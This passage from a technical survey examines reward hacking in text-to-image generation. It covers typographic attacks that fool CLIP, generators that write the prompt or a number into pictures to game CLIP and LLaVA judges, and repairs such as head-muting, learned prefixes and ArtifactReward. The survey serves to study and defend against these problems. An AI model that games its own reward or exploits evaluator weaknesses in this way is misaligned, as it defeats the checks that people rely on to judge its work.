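where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a fixed prompt, ranking pictures by this probability is the same as ranking them by p(image | text), which includes how common such a picture is. Plain CLIP's ideal score lacks that term, so it can favour a crammed beach scene over a normal photograph. An ideal CLIP-JEM would penalise the crammed scene for being rare. The real model only approximates this, since it learns from a limited number of failed pictures.

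CLIP-JEM makes a picture from random pixels in only 50 steps, without using distorted copies. Ganz and Elad compared several sizes of the model on 30,000 COCO captions, using CLIP scores from the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, multiplied by 100.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, large, better of two results | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt base | 34.8 | 31.6 |
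| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt large | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt XXL | 23.4 | 33.5 |

At the same size, the new training cut the FID from 47.6 to 26.7, a large gain in realism. Dedicated image generators still do better, with 12.2 for GLIDE and 9.1 for GigaGAN. Ganz and Elad also report that CLIP-JEM is a better measure of edited images than plain CLIP, because it resists adversarial changes and responds more to poor image quality. The extra training took a lot of computation. It ran for 20,000 steps, and the program had to search for new overrated pictures throughout.

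The ViT-B/32 version had the highest CLIP score in the table and the worst FID. It has the same architecture as the scoring model, so its images may have exploited weaknesses that the two networks share. The ConvNeXt base version, whose image encoder has the same number of parameters, had a CLIP score 2.9 points lower, but its FID was about half as high.

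## Writing the prompt into the picture

When researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) calls this a typographic attack: adding text to a picture so that a model misclassifies it. The attack needs only pen and paper, whereas adversarial pixel patterns have to be found by computer search. Written words are also large, so they survive the shifting and resizing that break up faint patterns.

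Goh's team found individual units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one idea in several forms, and called them multimodal neurons. One responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activated this finance neuron, and CLIP then classified the dog as a piggy bank.

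Text in an image can strongly affect how CLIP classifies it. In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appears eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. At CLIP's usual logit scale of 100, those odds mean that the image's cosine similarity to the "iPod" label was only about 0.06 higher than to the "meerkat" label.

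Better-worded captions can reduce the error in classification. If the options include "an apple with a note that says iPod", CLIP may well score that one highest. This fix isn't available in image generation, because the prompt is fixed and CLIP compares different pictures against it. If the prompt is "an iPod", any picture with the word "iPod" on it gets the extra score.

### Why written words count as evidence

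An ideal CLIP would rank pictures by how likely people are to put the prompt beside them, and writing visible in a picture is often a good clue to that likelihood. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) point out that the text on products, signs and labels often names the thing it is attached to.

Suppose people give the caption "honey" to one in 50 pictures of an unlabelled jar of golden liquid, which might also be syrup or oil, and to one in two pictures of the same jar with a label that reads "honey". The labelled jar is then 25 times as likely to have the caption, so its ideal score is higher by ln 25 = 3.2, or 0.032 in the raw cosine. If one in ten pictures of a white card with only the word "honey" on it has that caption, the card's ideal score is higher than the unlabelled jar's by ln 5 = 1.6, or 0.016. Even a perfectly trained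 CLIP would therefore score the card above the unlabelled jar, although someone who asked for a picture of honey would want the jar.

People who post a photograph of an apple with an "iPod" note on it, however, would probably mention the apple, so an ideal score would favour "iPod" much less than CLIP does. CLIP probably makes this mistake because pictures with wrong labels are rare, while accurate labels are common.

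Materzyńska and colleagues tested how well CLIP reads by making images of 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters, all on white backgrounds. Given a text and 20,000 images to choose from, CLIP picked the matching image 91% of the time for real words and 79% of the time for random strings. It had almost certainly never seen the random strings in a photograph, so it must respond to the letters themselves and not just to the look of familiar words.

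The meaning of a written word also affects the image vector. In another test, the team used only the image encoder to compare photographs with pictures of words. CLIP matched photographs of places to the right word out of 365 in 15.6% of cases, and ImageNet photographs to the right word out of 1,000 in 10.6%. Guessing would succeed less than 0.3% of the time in either test. Writing the prompt on a picture can therefore raise the score in two ways, by matching the prompt's spelling and by moving the image vector towards pictures of the thing the prompt names.

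### Players who wrote instead of drawing

Many people encountered this weakness through paint.wtf, a drawing game by Roboflow. Players submitted more than 100,000 drawings in the week it launched, and one of the first tricks they found was writing the prompt in the drawing.

The game's makers used CLIP to detect the trick. They computed the text vector for "An image that contains handwriting" and compared each submission with it. If the submission was closer to that phrase than to the prompt, the game lowered its score.

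This rule takes almost no compute, but writing out the prompt raises the prompt's score as well as the score for handwriting. The more it raises the prompt's score, the less likely the rule is to penalize it. For example, the rule penalizes a canvas that scores 0.30 for handwriting and 0.28 for the prompt, but not if neater lettering raises the prompt's score to 0.32.

The rule could also lower the scores of good drawings. One player answered "World's Most Fabulous Monster" with a monster on the cover of *Vogue*, where the lettering was part of the joke. Roboflow found that the penalty needed careful tuning for this reason. It gave no figures for how many cheats the penalty caught or how many legitimate drawings it marked down.

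### Programs that learned the same trick

CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts coloured curves to raise the CLIP score, sometimes draws what look like words from the prompt without being programmed to write. Frans and colleagues found letters resembling "Yeti" in the corner of its drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie", and words resembling "third" and "eye" scattered through the one for "Third Eye". For the prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", it drew a smiling face followed by something like "CLIPDRAW". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the drawings don't show how common it is.

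The drawing for "Hashtag" consisted largely of the word itself, many times over. Frans and colleagues reduced this with a negative prompt, a text that the picture should not match. In effect, the program then maximised

cos(image, "Hashtag") − 0.3 × cos(image, "Words and text").

The new drawing contained fewer words but still had some. The team also warned that many negative prompts have a negligible effect and that consistently effective ones are hard to find.

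When Materzyńska and colleagues steered VQGAN with CLIP, the images for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police" contained letters of those words. This contradicts Frans and colleagues, who thought that VQGAN could not write text at all because it is limited to images like the natural ones it was trained on.

To measure the habit, they compared plain CLIP with two altered versions of its score. Each version multiplies the image vector and the text vector by a matrix W, which keeps only some of the directions in CLIP's space, and then takes the cosine:

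score = cos(W**v**, W**c**).

The team trained these matrices on ImageNet photographs with random words written on them. The "forget to spell" matrix brings a photograph with writing closer to the same photograph without writing, and moves it away from the written word. This matrix keeps 256 directions. The "learn to spell" matrix does the opposite and keeps 64 directions.

With each score, the team generated images for 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings and ran a text detector on them. An image counted as containing text if the detected word covered more than 10% of the picture and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Across all prompts, the detection rate for "learn to spell" images was 25.4 percentage points higher than for plain CLIP images and 54.9 points higher than for "forget to spell" images. Plain CLIP's rate was therefore about 29 points higher than that of "forget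 to spell", so at least 29% of its images contained detected text.

The criterion is rough, because two letters can easily match by accident with a long prompt such as "economics", while small lettering like the corner "Yeti" would not count. These errors affect all three scores, so the differences between the scores are more reliable than any single rate. But "forget to spell" images for nonsense strings still had a text-like texture, which looked more like Asian scripts than Latin letters. A detector that looks for the prompt's letters would miss this texture, so part of the measured improvement may come from writing that changed form rather than disappeared.

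Images generated with plain CLIP contained written text more often when the prompt was a nonsense string than when it was a real word. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that a string such as "vfnpcd" has no visual meaning, so an image can match it only by spelling it out. The same is probably true, to a lesser degree, of abstract words and unfamiliar names.

### Eight turtles and the word "six"

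A reward based on a model's written description of an image can be gamed in the same way. The counting experiment by Black and colleagues replaced CLIP with LLaVA, a vision-language model that takes a picture and a question and replies in text. LLaVA described each image, and the reward was a score from a program called BERTScore, which measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained.

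The prompts asked for a specific number of animals, and the generator trained with DDPO learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. If LLaVA took the number from the text, its description would match the prompt however many animals the image showed.

The bad spelling suggests that the lettering only had to be legible enough to change some of LLaVA's answers. Black and colleagues present the image as an illustration and don't report how often such writing appeared. They had no general remedy, so for their main results they chose by hand the last version of each generator before its images got worse.

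LLaVA processes pictures through a CLIP image encoder, so the weakness may come partly from the encoder. The experiment can't separate that effect from LLaVA's own tendency to treat writing in a picture as an answer.

### The attention heads that carry text

Later work found where in CLIP information about written words enters the image vector. The encoder represents each patch of the picture as a vector, called a token. It also adds a class token, which gathers information about the whole picture and finally becomes the image vector. Every layer has several attention heads, each of which gives every token a weight and copies information from the tokens with high weights into the class token.

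Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and wrote the name of a wrong category on each. At every layer of five CLIP models of different sizes, they trained one simple classifier to predict the true category from the class token and another to predict the written one. Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the written word was nearly absent in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the second classifier identified the written word more than 99% of the time.

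The team then looked for the attention heads responsible. They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image patches went to that strip. In the smallest model, most heads gave the strip no extra attention. A few, all in the second half of the network, gave it far more than average. The class token began to encode the written word just after those layers.

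The head with the strongest preference also reacted to text that the researchers had not added. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, its attention to the patches fell into two groups, low and high. The researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in the high group.

Attention alone doesn't prove that a head causes the error, so Hufe and colleagues fixed the share α of attention that the selected heads gave to the class token itself, leaving 1 − α for the patches. As α rose towards 1, these heads copied less from the picture, and the probability of the written category fell while that of the real object rose. Lowering α made the attack stronger. This is good evidence that the heads carry the written word into the image vector.

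Dyslexify repairs this by switching such heads off. It ranks the heads by their attention to text and removes them one at a time, keeping a removal only if it improves accuracy on pictures with wrong labels. It stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures drops by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row fail to help. It removed 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of the 576 in the largest. Accuracy on the pictures with wrong labels rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the ordinary versions changed by less than one point.

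In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) later showed that the heads can be found without labelled pictures. They trained a network that breaks each head's output into many features, and collected the pictures that activated each feature most. For some heads, the pictures in each set looked alike, such as a set of Siamese cats, while for others they had only writing in common. The average similarity within the sets, called the Clarity Score, is therefore low for heads that handle text, so the team muted the heads with the lowest scores.

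The choice of heads matters. Muting random sets of the same size, drawn 20 times for each of five models, changed accuracy on pictures with added text by between −5 and +8 points on average. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 12 points. Liu, Ye and colleagues gained 13 to 23 points on a related test by muting the heads they chose. This was more than the best random draw for every model, though the margin for the largest model was only 0.2 points.

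They also found that these heads respond to the shape of letters whether or not the letters spell anything. Scrambled characters produced a similar ranking of heads to real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.79 in another. Muting these heads might therefore also reduce the reward for near-words such as "ttutttas". The team expects muting to protect less against text that doesn't look like print, such as handwriting and faint or heavily warped letters.

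### What the repairs gain and what they cost

The "forget to spell" matrix was an early fix as well as a measuring tool. It raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes stuck to them. But the matrix discards half of CLIP's 512 directions, some of which also help to recognise objects.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged and altered the text that goes in. They trained a single artificial word to stand before the name of a category, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". The training loss has two parts:

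L = L_defence + 3 × L_identity.

The defence loss is low when CLIP recognises the real object despite a wrong word on the picture. The identity loss is the KL divergence between CLIP's predictions on ordinary pictures with and without the prefix, so it keeps the prefix from changing what the category names mean. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on ordinary pictures with the prefix fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

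Azuma and Matsui compared the prefix with the matrix and with PAINT, which fine-tunes the image encoder on pictures with misleading text and then mixes the new weights with the old. All three used the same version of CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on ten collections of ordinary pictures, on the same collections with wrong words added by computer, and on three sets of real-world attacks.

| Repair | Ordinary pictures | Words added by computer | Real-world attacks |
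|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear projection ("forget to spell") | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Learned prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection and the prefix gain about the same on real-world attacks, but the projection loses 12 points on ordinary pictures while the prefix loses less than one, so the prefix is better for general use. PAINT did best on pictures with words added by computer, the kind it had trained on.

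Liu, Ye and colleagues compared the prefix with removing heads on five larger models. Their tests included Azuma and Matsui's RTA-100 (1,000 pictures), the sticky-note photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, and 5,000 pictures to which an image editor had added things like neon signs and billboards.

| Repair | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Sticky notes | Edited-in signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
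| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Learned prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Heads with low Clarity Scores, always muted | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| The same heads, muted only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

The method in the last row mutes a head only if its output for a picture is much larger than its usual output for pictures without text. This recovers most of the loss on ordinary pictures but lowers the score under attack by a few points. Dyslexify and the prefix perform about equally here, and the newer method outperforms both. The exact margins call for some caution because Hufe and colleagues had reported better figures for Dyslexify, including an average of 70.7% on the sticky notes, from a run with more data.

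In Hufe and colleagues' own tests, a much simpler repair, blurring any text that a detector found in the picture, did better than Dyslexify. Averaged over the five models, it raised accuracy on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures from 52% to 77%, compared with 72% for Dyslexify, and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary pictures. However, the detector has to run on every picture, while removing heads is a one-time change. The extra work is trivial when choosing among 16 finished images, but more of a burden in a search that scores the picture hundreds of times. Such a search might also find lettering that CLIP can read but the detector misses.

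These comparisons all use fixed pictures, so they are weak evidence about image generation. Hufe and colleagues considered it infeasible to test Dyslexify against attacks designed to get around it, because an attacker can't follow a gradient to change a written word. But CLIPDraw and VQGAN-CLIP do produce letters by following a gradient, through small changes to curves or latent codes. A direct test would be to run either program against a model without its text heads and count the words in the resulting images. Of the repairs compared here, only the projection has been tested in a similar way, and it reduced the lettering but did not eliminate it.

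The repairs may also do little for judges like LLaVA, which use the patch tokens as well as the class token, because Dyslexify only keeps text out of the class token. Liu, Ye and colleagues instead set the whole output of the selected heads to zero in three families of vision-language models. Accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by about one point for a Gemma 3 model and didn't change for the InternVL3.5 model, so this method does not yet solve the problem in the turtle example.

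### When the prompt asks for text

Some prompts require text in the image, such as "a shop window with a sign that says OPEN". CLIP's ability to read helps make the score useful for these prompts, and most of the fixes impair that ability.

The projection does the most damage to CLIP's ability to read. In a test with about 20,000 real words, plain CLIP matched a picture of a word to the right text 76% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the "forget to spell" version. Dyslexify does less damage. Hufe and colleagues tested word recognition on cropped photographs of real text and found losses of 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of possible answers. One of the smaller models fell from 66% to 36% on the easier version of the test. They advise against using the altered models where reading matters. Liu, Ye and colleagues expected a similar loss but left measuring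 it to later work. Muting heads only when they are unusually active wouldn't avoid the loss, because a sign the user asked for activates them just as an unwanted one does.

The prefix is easier to switch off because it is only an extra word in the prompt. A program could leave it out whenever the user asks for lettering. However, Azuma and Matsui trained it on single category names, so it is unclear where to put it in a prompt with several nouns.

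Prompts that ask for both a scene and specific text are the hardest. With "a bakery with a sign that says BREAD", plain CLIP may reward an image with huge letters and hardly any bakery, while a model that can't recognize text won't penalize a sign that says "BRAED". It would make more sense to score the two parts separately, using a repaired score for the bakery and a text detector for the sign's spelling.

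## Scorers that replaced plain CLIP and how they are gamed

CLIP's training data did not include people's choices between pictures. From 2022, researchers built scorers that learn from human ratings, detect particular objects or answer questions about a picture. These scorers usually match people's judgments better than CLIP does, and training a generator on them tends to damage its pictures less. But the training can still raise their scores without improving the pictures, and the faults differ between scorers.

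### Training on the CLIP score alone

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise only its CLIP score. Their version of GRPO raised the average from 0.363 to 0.421, compared with 0.418 for ReFL and 0.381 for DDPO. They reported no other measurement for these runs, so we can't tell from these scores whether the images improved.

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, also trained on CLIPScore but reported results only on the other scorers, to avoid quoting an inflated CLIPScore. They used a consistency model, a relative of the diffusion model that needs only about eight steps per picture, and followed the scorer's gradient back through all the steps. The pictures averaged 0.04 on ImageReward without a penalty for moving away from the original generator, and between 0.23 and 0.44 with one, depending on its formula. Shekhar and Zhang concluded that training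 on CLIPScore helps pictures match their prompts but does little for image quality, which is consistent with CLIPScore having no term for realism.

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo collapsed when trained with DRaFT on plain CLIP similarity. Its overall GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13, and its success rate on single-object prompts fell from 99% to 38%. Training with ImageReward, HPSv2 or PickScore left the overall score between 0.66 and 0.70. The settings may have contributed to this one collapse, but the comparison suggests that plain CLIP is more fragile than the other three rewards when training follows the reward's gradient.

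### Learning a score from people's choices

A reward model is a scorer that learns to predict human judgements and then serves as a reward. Its training data usually consist of pairs of pictures for the same prompt, with a person's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a picture's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)])).

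Training minimises the average of

L = −ln [ 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)])) ],

where c is the prompt, x_w the picture that the person chose and x_l the one they rejected. If the chosen picture scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted chance of that choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Had the person chosen the other picture, the loss would be 1.31. This is the Elo formula in different units, with one point of reward worth about 174 Elo points.

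The loss depends on which picture annotators chose, but not on why they chose it. Suppose they choose the more colourful of two otherwise equal pictures 60% of the time. The scorer fits their choices best if it gives the more colourful picture an extra ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points. This matches their average preference, but a generator can then raise its score by 0.41 points by adding colour to every picture, including those where the annotators would have objected. The loss also doesn't correct the scorer if it gives extra points for colours stronger than any in its training pairs.

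PickScore and HPSv2 both fine-tune OpenCLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP, on people's choices between pictures. Each score is still a similarity between an image vector and a text vector. The two differ mainly in their data, which Clark and colleagues describe. PickScore's pairs come from a web app whose users generated pictures and chose between them. For HPSv2, annotators compared pictures that many generators had made from COCO captions and a collection of users' prompts.

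ImageReward is built on BLIP instead of CLIP. It combines image and text features through cross-attention before producing a score, so it doesn't have to reduce the image to a single vector before processing the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt and feeds CLIP's image features into a small network that predicts a rating from 1 to 10. Shekhar and Zhang warn that a generator trained on this rating may make repetitive images that don't fit their prompts.

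### Detectors and models that answer questions

An object detector such as Grounding DINO takes a picture and a list of object names and draws a box around each object it finds. A program can then compare the boxes with the prompt to check whether the requested objects are present and in the right places. Colours, lighting and anatomy hardly affect the result, as long as the detector still recognises the objects.

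Other scorers use multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text. VQAScore is the probability that such a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. UnifiedReward is fine-tuned to write out a rating. HPSv3 is trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, like HPSv2, but uses a multimodal language model instead of CLIP.

These models process the whole prompt together with the picture, so they can in principle check which object is red or how many there are. But they need far more computation. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 160 times as many operations per picture as for a reward model built on CLIP. The turtle pictures that DDPO labelled with a number show that a multimodal judge can be gamed too.

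### How well the scorers agree with people

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces TIA2, a benchmark for comparing scorers with human judgement. It has 550 prompts, each with 50 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three annotators marked every picture as a good or bad match for its prompt, and 42% of the pictures were marked good by a majority.

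The first three columns of figures below give the chance that a good picture outscores a bad one for the same prompt, where guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the average precision among the five highest-scoring pictures for each counting prompt, which is 1 if people called all five good.

| Scorer | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects | Top five, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
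| BLIP-2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| TextNorm | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

ImageReward and PickScore were trained on human preferences, and overall they agree with people better than CLIP does. But ImageReward was no better than CLIP at the top of the rankings for counting prompts, which is the part that matters when a program keeps only the highest-scoring image.

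Kim and colleagues concluded that overoptimisation is worst when the reward agrees poorly with human judgement. When they used each scorer to choose the best of 16, 64 and 256 pictures, BLIP-2's choices got worse as the pool grew, and some of CLIP's became less realistic. Too much fine-tuning on any of the four older scorers harmed both image quality and how well the pictures matched their prompts. The conclusion is plausible and fits the later collapse under plain CLIP, but the evidence for ranking the scorers this way is largely sample pictures.

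Their proposed repair, TextNorm, compares the prompt with near misses. For the prompt c₀, a language model writes similar prompts c₁ to cₘ with different meanings, such as "two horses" and "four horses" for "three horses". The new reward is

exp(r(x, c₀) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, cⱼ) / τ),

where the sum includes c₀ and the constant τ sets how strongly differences count. Suppose that τ is 1 and a glossy picture of four horses scores 22.0 for "three horses", 22.5 for "four horses" and 21.0 for "two horses". A duller picture that does show three horses scores 21.5, 20.5 and 20.5. The plain score ranks the glossy picture first. TextNorm gives it 0.33 and the duller picture 0.58, because anything that raises a picture's score for all the prompts equally cancels out.

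The full method applies this to ImageReward and PickScore and combines the two. Combining them seems to help more than using near misses. Averaged over all prompts, PickScore alone had a 0.76 chance of ranking a good picture above a bad one. Near misses raised this to 0.78, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.82. With random prompts instead of near misses, it fell to 0.64.

Annotators then compared a generator trained on TextNorm by reinforcement learning with the original generator and with versions trained on ImageReward and PickScore. Depending on the generator it was compared with, the TextNorm version won 42 to 51% of the time on prompt match and lost 15 to 29%. On image quality, it won 10 to 21% and lost 33 to 47%. Kim and colleagues suspect the weaker image quality came from tuning TextNorm on TIA2, whose annotators mainly judged prompt match. The formula may also contribute, since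 how good an image looks is one of the things it cancels out.

Learned scorers have a smaller advantage over CLIP on pictures from newer generators. Kao and colleagues tested scorers on 1,000 expert-judged pairs of pictures from the MMRB2 benchmark. CLIPScore agreed with the experts on 52.6% of pairs, barely above guessing, and ImageReward on 53.0%. PickScore reached 57.4%, HPSv3 59.4% and UnifiedReward 59.8%. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, reached 70.8% when it compared the two pictures side by side.

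### Pictures with more detail than the prompt

Ba and colleagues found that CLIP and some of its successors give lower scores to pictures with more detail than the prompt mentions. They had a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones, generated pictures from both versions and scored all the pictures against the short prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the detailed prompts lowered the average CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914, but raised the aesthetic predictor's score from 6.56 to 6.78. HPSv2 and PickScore hardly changed.

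Their explanation treats the CLIP score as a ratio of information:

CLIP score ≈ I(x; c) / √( I(c) × I(x) ),

where I(x) is the information in the picture, I(c) the information in the prompt and I(x; c) what they share. Suppose that the prompt holds 4 units and both pictures include all of them. A plain picture with 5 units in total would score 4 / √20 = 0.89, and a detailed one with 10 units would score 4 / √40 = 0.63. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because a cosine between two learned vectors doesn't measure information in this way. But an ideal CLIP could show the same tendency for a different reason. Someone who posts a picture of a dog on a beach with a storm coming in will probably mention the storm, which makes the caption "a dog on a beach" less likely.

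The team trained new scorers on sets of three pictures. Two came from an existing collection in which a person had chosen one over the other. The third was a detailed picture that the team ranked best without asking anyone. The new scorers placed the detailed picture above the person's choice 100% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore and 53% for CLIP. But on the pairs that people had judged, the new scorers agreed with the person's choice only 65 to 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore. The new scorers may have learned to recognise the generators that made the detailed pictures.

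The scorers were still useful as rewards. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the generator trained on the team's picture-only scorer to the original generator in 71% of comparisons, and to one trained on PickScore in 62%.

### One generator trained on four rewards

Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, used different kinds of scorer to train Janus-Pro, a multimodal model that builds a picture piece by piece, in versions with one billion and seven billion parameters. Separate runs used HPS, Grounding DINO, the two combined, and a multimodal model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the team also tracked a range of other scorers.

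| Reward | What improved | What got worse | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and predicted aesthetics | Object and prompt-match scores | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | HPS, aesthetics and image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Fine-tuned judge | Its own score | HPS, aesthetics and image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
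| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | Realism of colour | Still over-saturated |

In the HPS run, the measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, so most of the gains were limited to the scorer used for training and those closely related to it.

All four rewards also led to distorted structure, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers penalise such faults, the team assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one that people had marked as containing an artifact. A scorer received one point for ranking the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

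| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor more often favoured the flawed picture. Grounding DINO usually gave both pictures the same score, but when the scores differed, it was right in 46 of 59 cases. Training a generator on a detector's score therefore does little to prevent a distorted racket, as long as the detector still recognises it as a racket.

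### A reward for clean structure

ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, is the repair that Hong and colleagues propose. It asks a multimodal language model whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) ).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the picture scores 0.25. The team used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the question, without retraining the model. In each round, a language model examined pictures that the scoring model had misjudged with the current question, suggested reasons for the errors and rewrote the question. The program kept the versions that worked best. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic style.

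The team then added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards and to the four-part reward of T2I-R1, an existing training method. GPT-4o graded the pictures on a benchmark called WISE. These are the results for the larger Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Consistency with prompt | Consistency with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.547 | – | 0.434 | – |
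| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.416 | 0.426 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.445 | 0.447 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.442 | 0.467 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| T2I-R1's four rewards | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.466 | 0.495 |

Realism rose in every case, most for HPS. Consistency with the prompt changed much less, and with HPS it stayed below the original generator's. The aesthetic grade for HPS fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

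Even without ArtifactReward, training with each reward improved the smaller Janus-Pro in all three grades. A run can therefore produce distorted limbs and still give better pictures on average. These grades come from GPT-4o, not people, and a language model may share some of ArtifactReward's weaknesses. ArtifactReward is also a proxy, so longer training might produce distorted pictures for which its answer is still "no".

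### A person nobody asked for

Kao and colleagues, from the same research group, found a different fault when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3. One prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person, and the picture still received a high HPSv3 score. The team suspects that reward models score images too highly for bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and the presence of people.

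Training with HPSv3 improved results on one test of prompt following and worsened them on another. The TIIF score on short prompts rose from 65.3% to 68.8%, but the UniGenBench++ score fell from 61.0% to 58.8%, a decline that testing on TIIF alone would have missed.

The team's alternative, AutoRubric-T2I, replaces the single learned score with a weighted checklist:

reward = Σⱼ wⱼ × p(yes | rule j, picture, prompt).

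A language model proposes rules that might explain people's choices between pictures in 256 pairs. A multimodal model scores every picture on every rule. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the human choices and drops rules that add little. The program repeats this for ten rounds, writing new rules for pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, and keeps up to 20 rules.

Using rules learned from HPSv3's own training data, AutoRubric-T2I reached 71.6% on TIIF and 62.7% on UniGenBench++. An older checklist method with the same judge reached 69.1% and 62.1%, so much of the improvement over HPSv3 seems to come from using a checklist at all. When 30 annotators chose among pictures from four generators on 20 prompts, they picked the AutoRubric-T2I version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The method needs 20 model runs per picture, about 3,400 times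 the computation of a CLIP-based reward model.

### Fewer failures or different ones

Better scorers reduce the damage from gaming. The clearest evidence comes from a comparison by Ba and colleagues, in which training on plain CLIP ruined a generator but training on any of three learned scorers did not. The generators trained on learned scorers still had faults. Training on PickScore distorted colours and lowered the GenEval colour result from 0.80 to 0.74. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes generators that produce gigantic lettering when the reward measures how well they render text.

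Too much optimisation against a learned scorer also does harm. Shekhar and Zhang gradually weakened the penalty that kept their generator close to the original. At first, both the reward and people's preference for the pictures rose, but then preference fell while the reward kept rising.

A scorer's agreement with people on ordinary pictures doesn't show where that point lies. Kao and colleagues found that HPSv2 matched human choices on 70.5% of pairs from PickScore's collection, but Hong and colleagues found that HPS could hardly distinguish clean pictures from distorted ones. A fault that is rare in the test pairs can become common after training.

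Scorers with different weaknesses can partly correct one another. Xue and colleagues trained FLUX, a stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, on a newer version of HPSv2, with and without the CLIP score:

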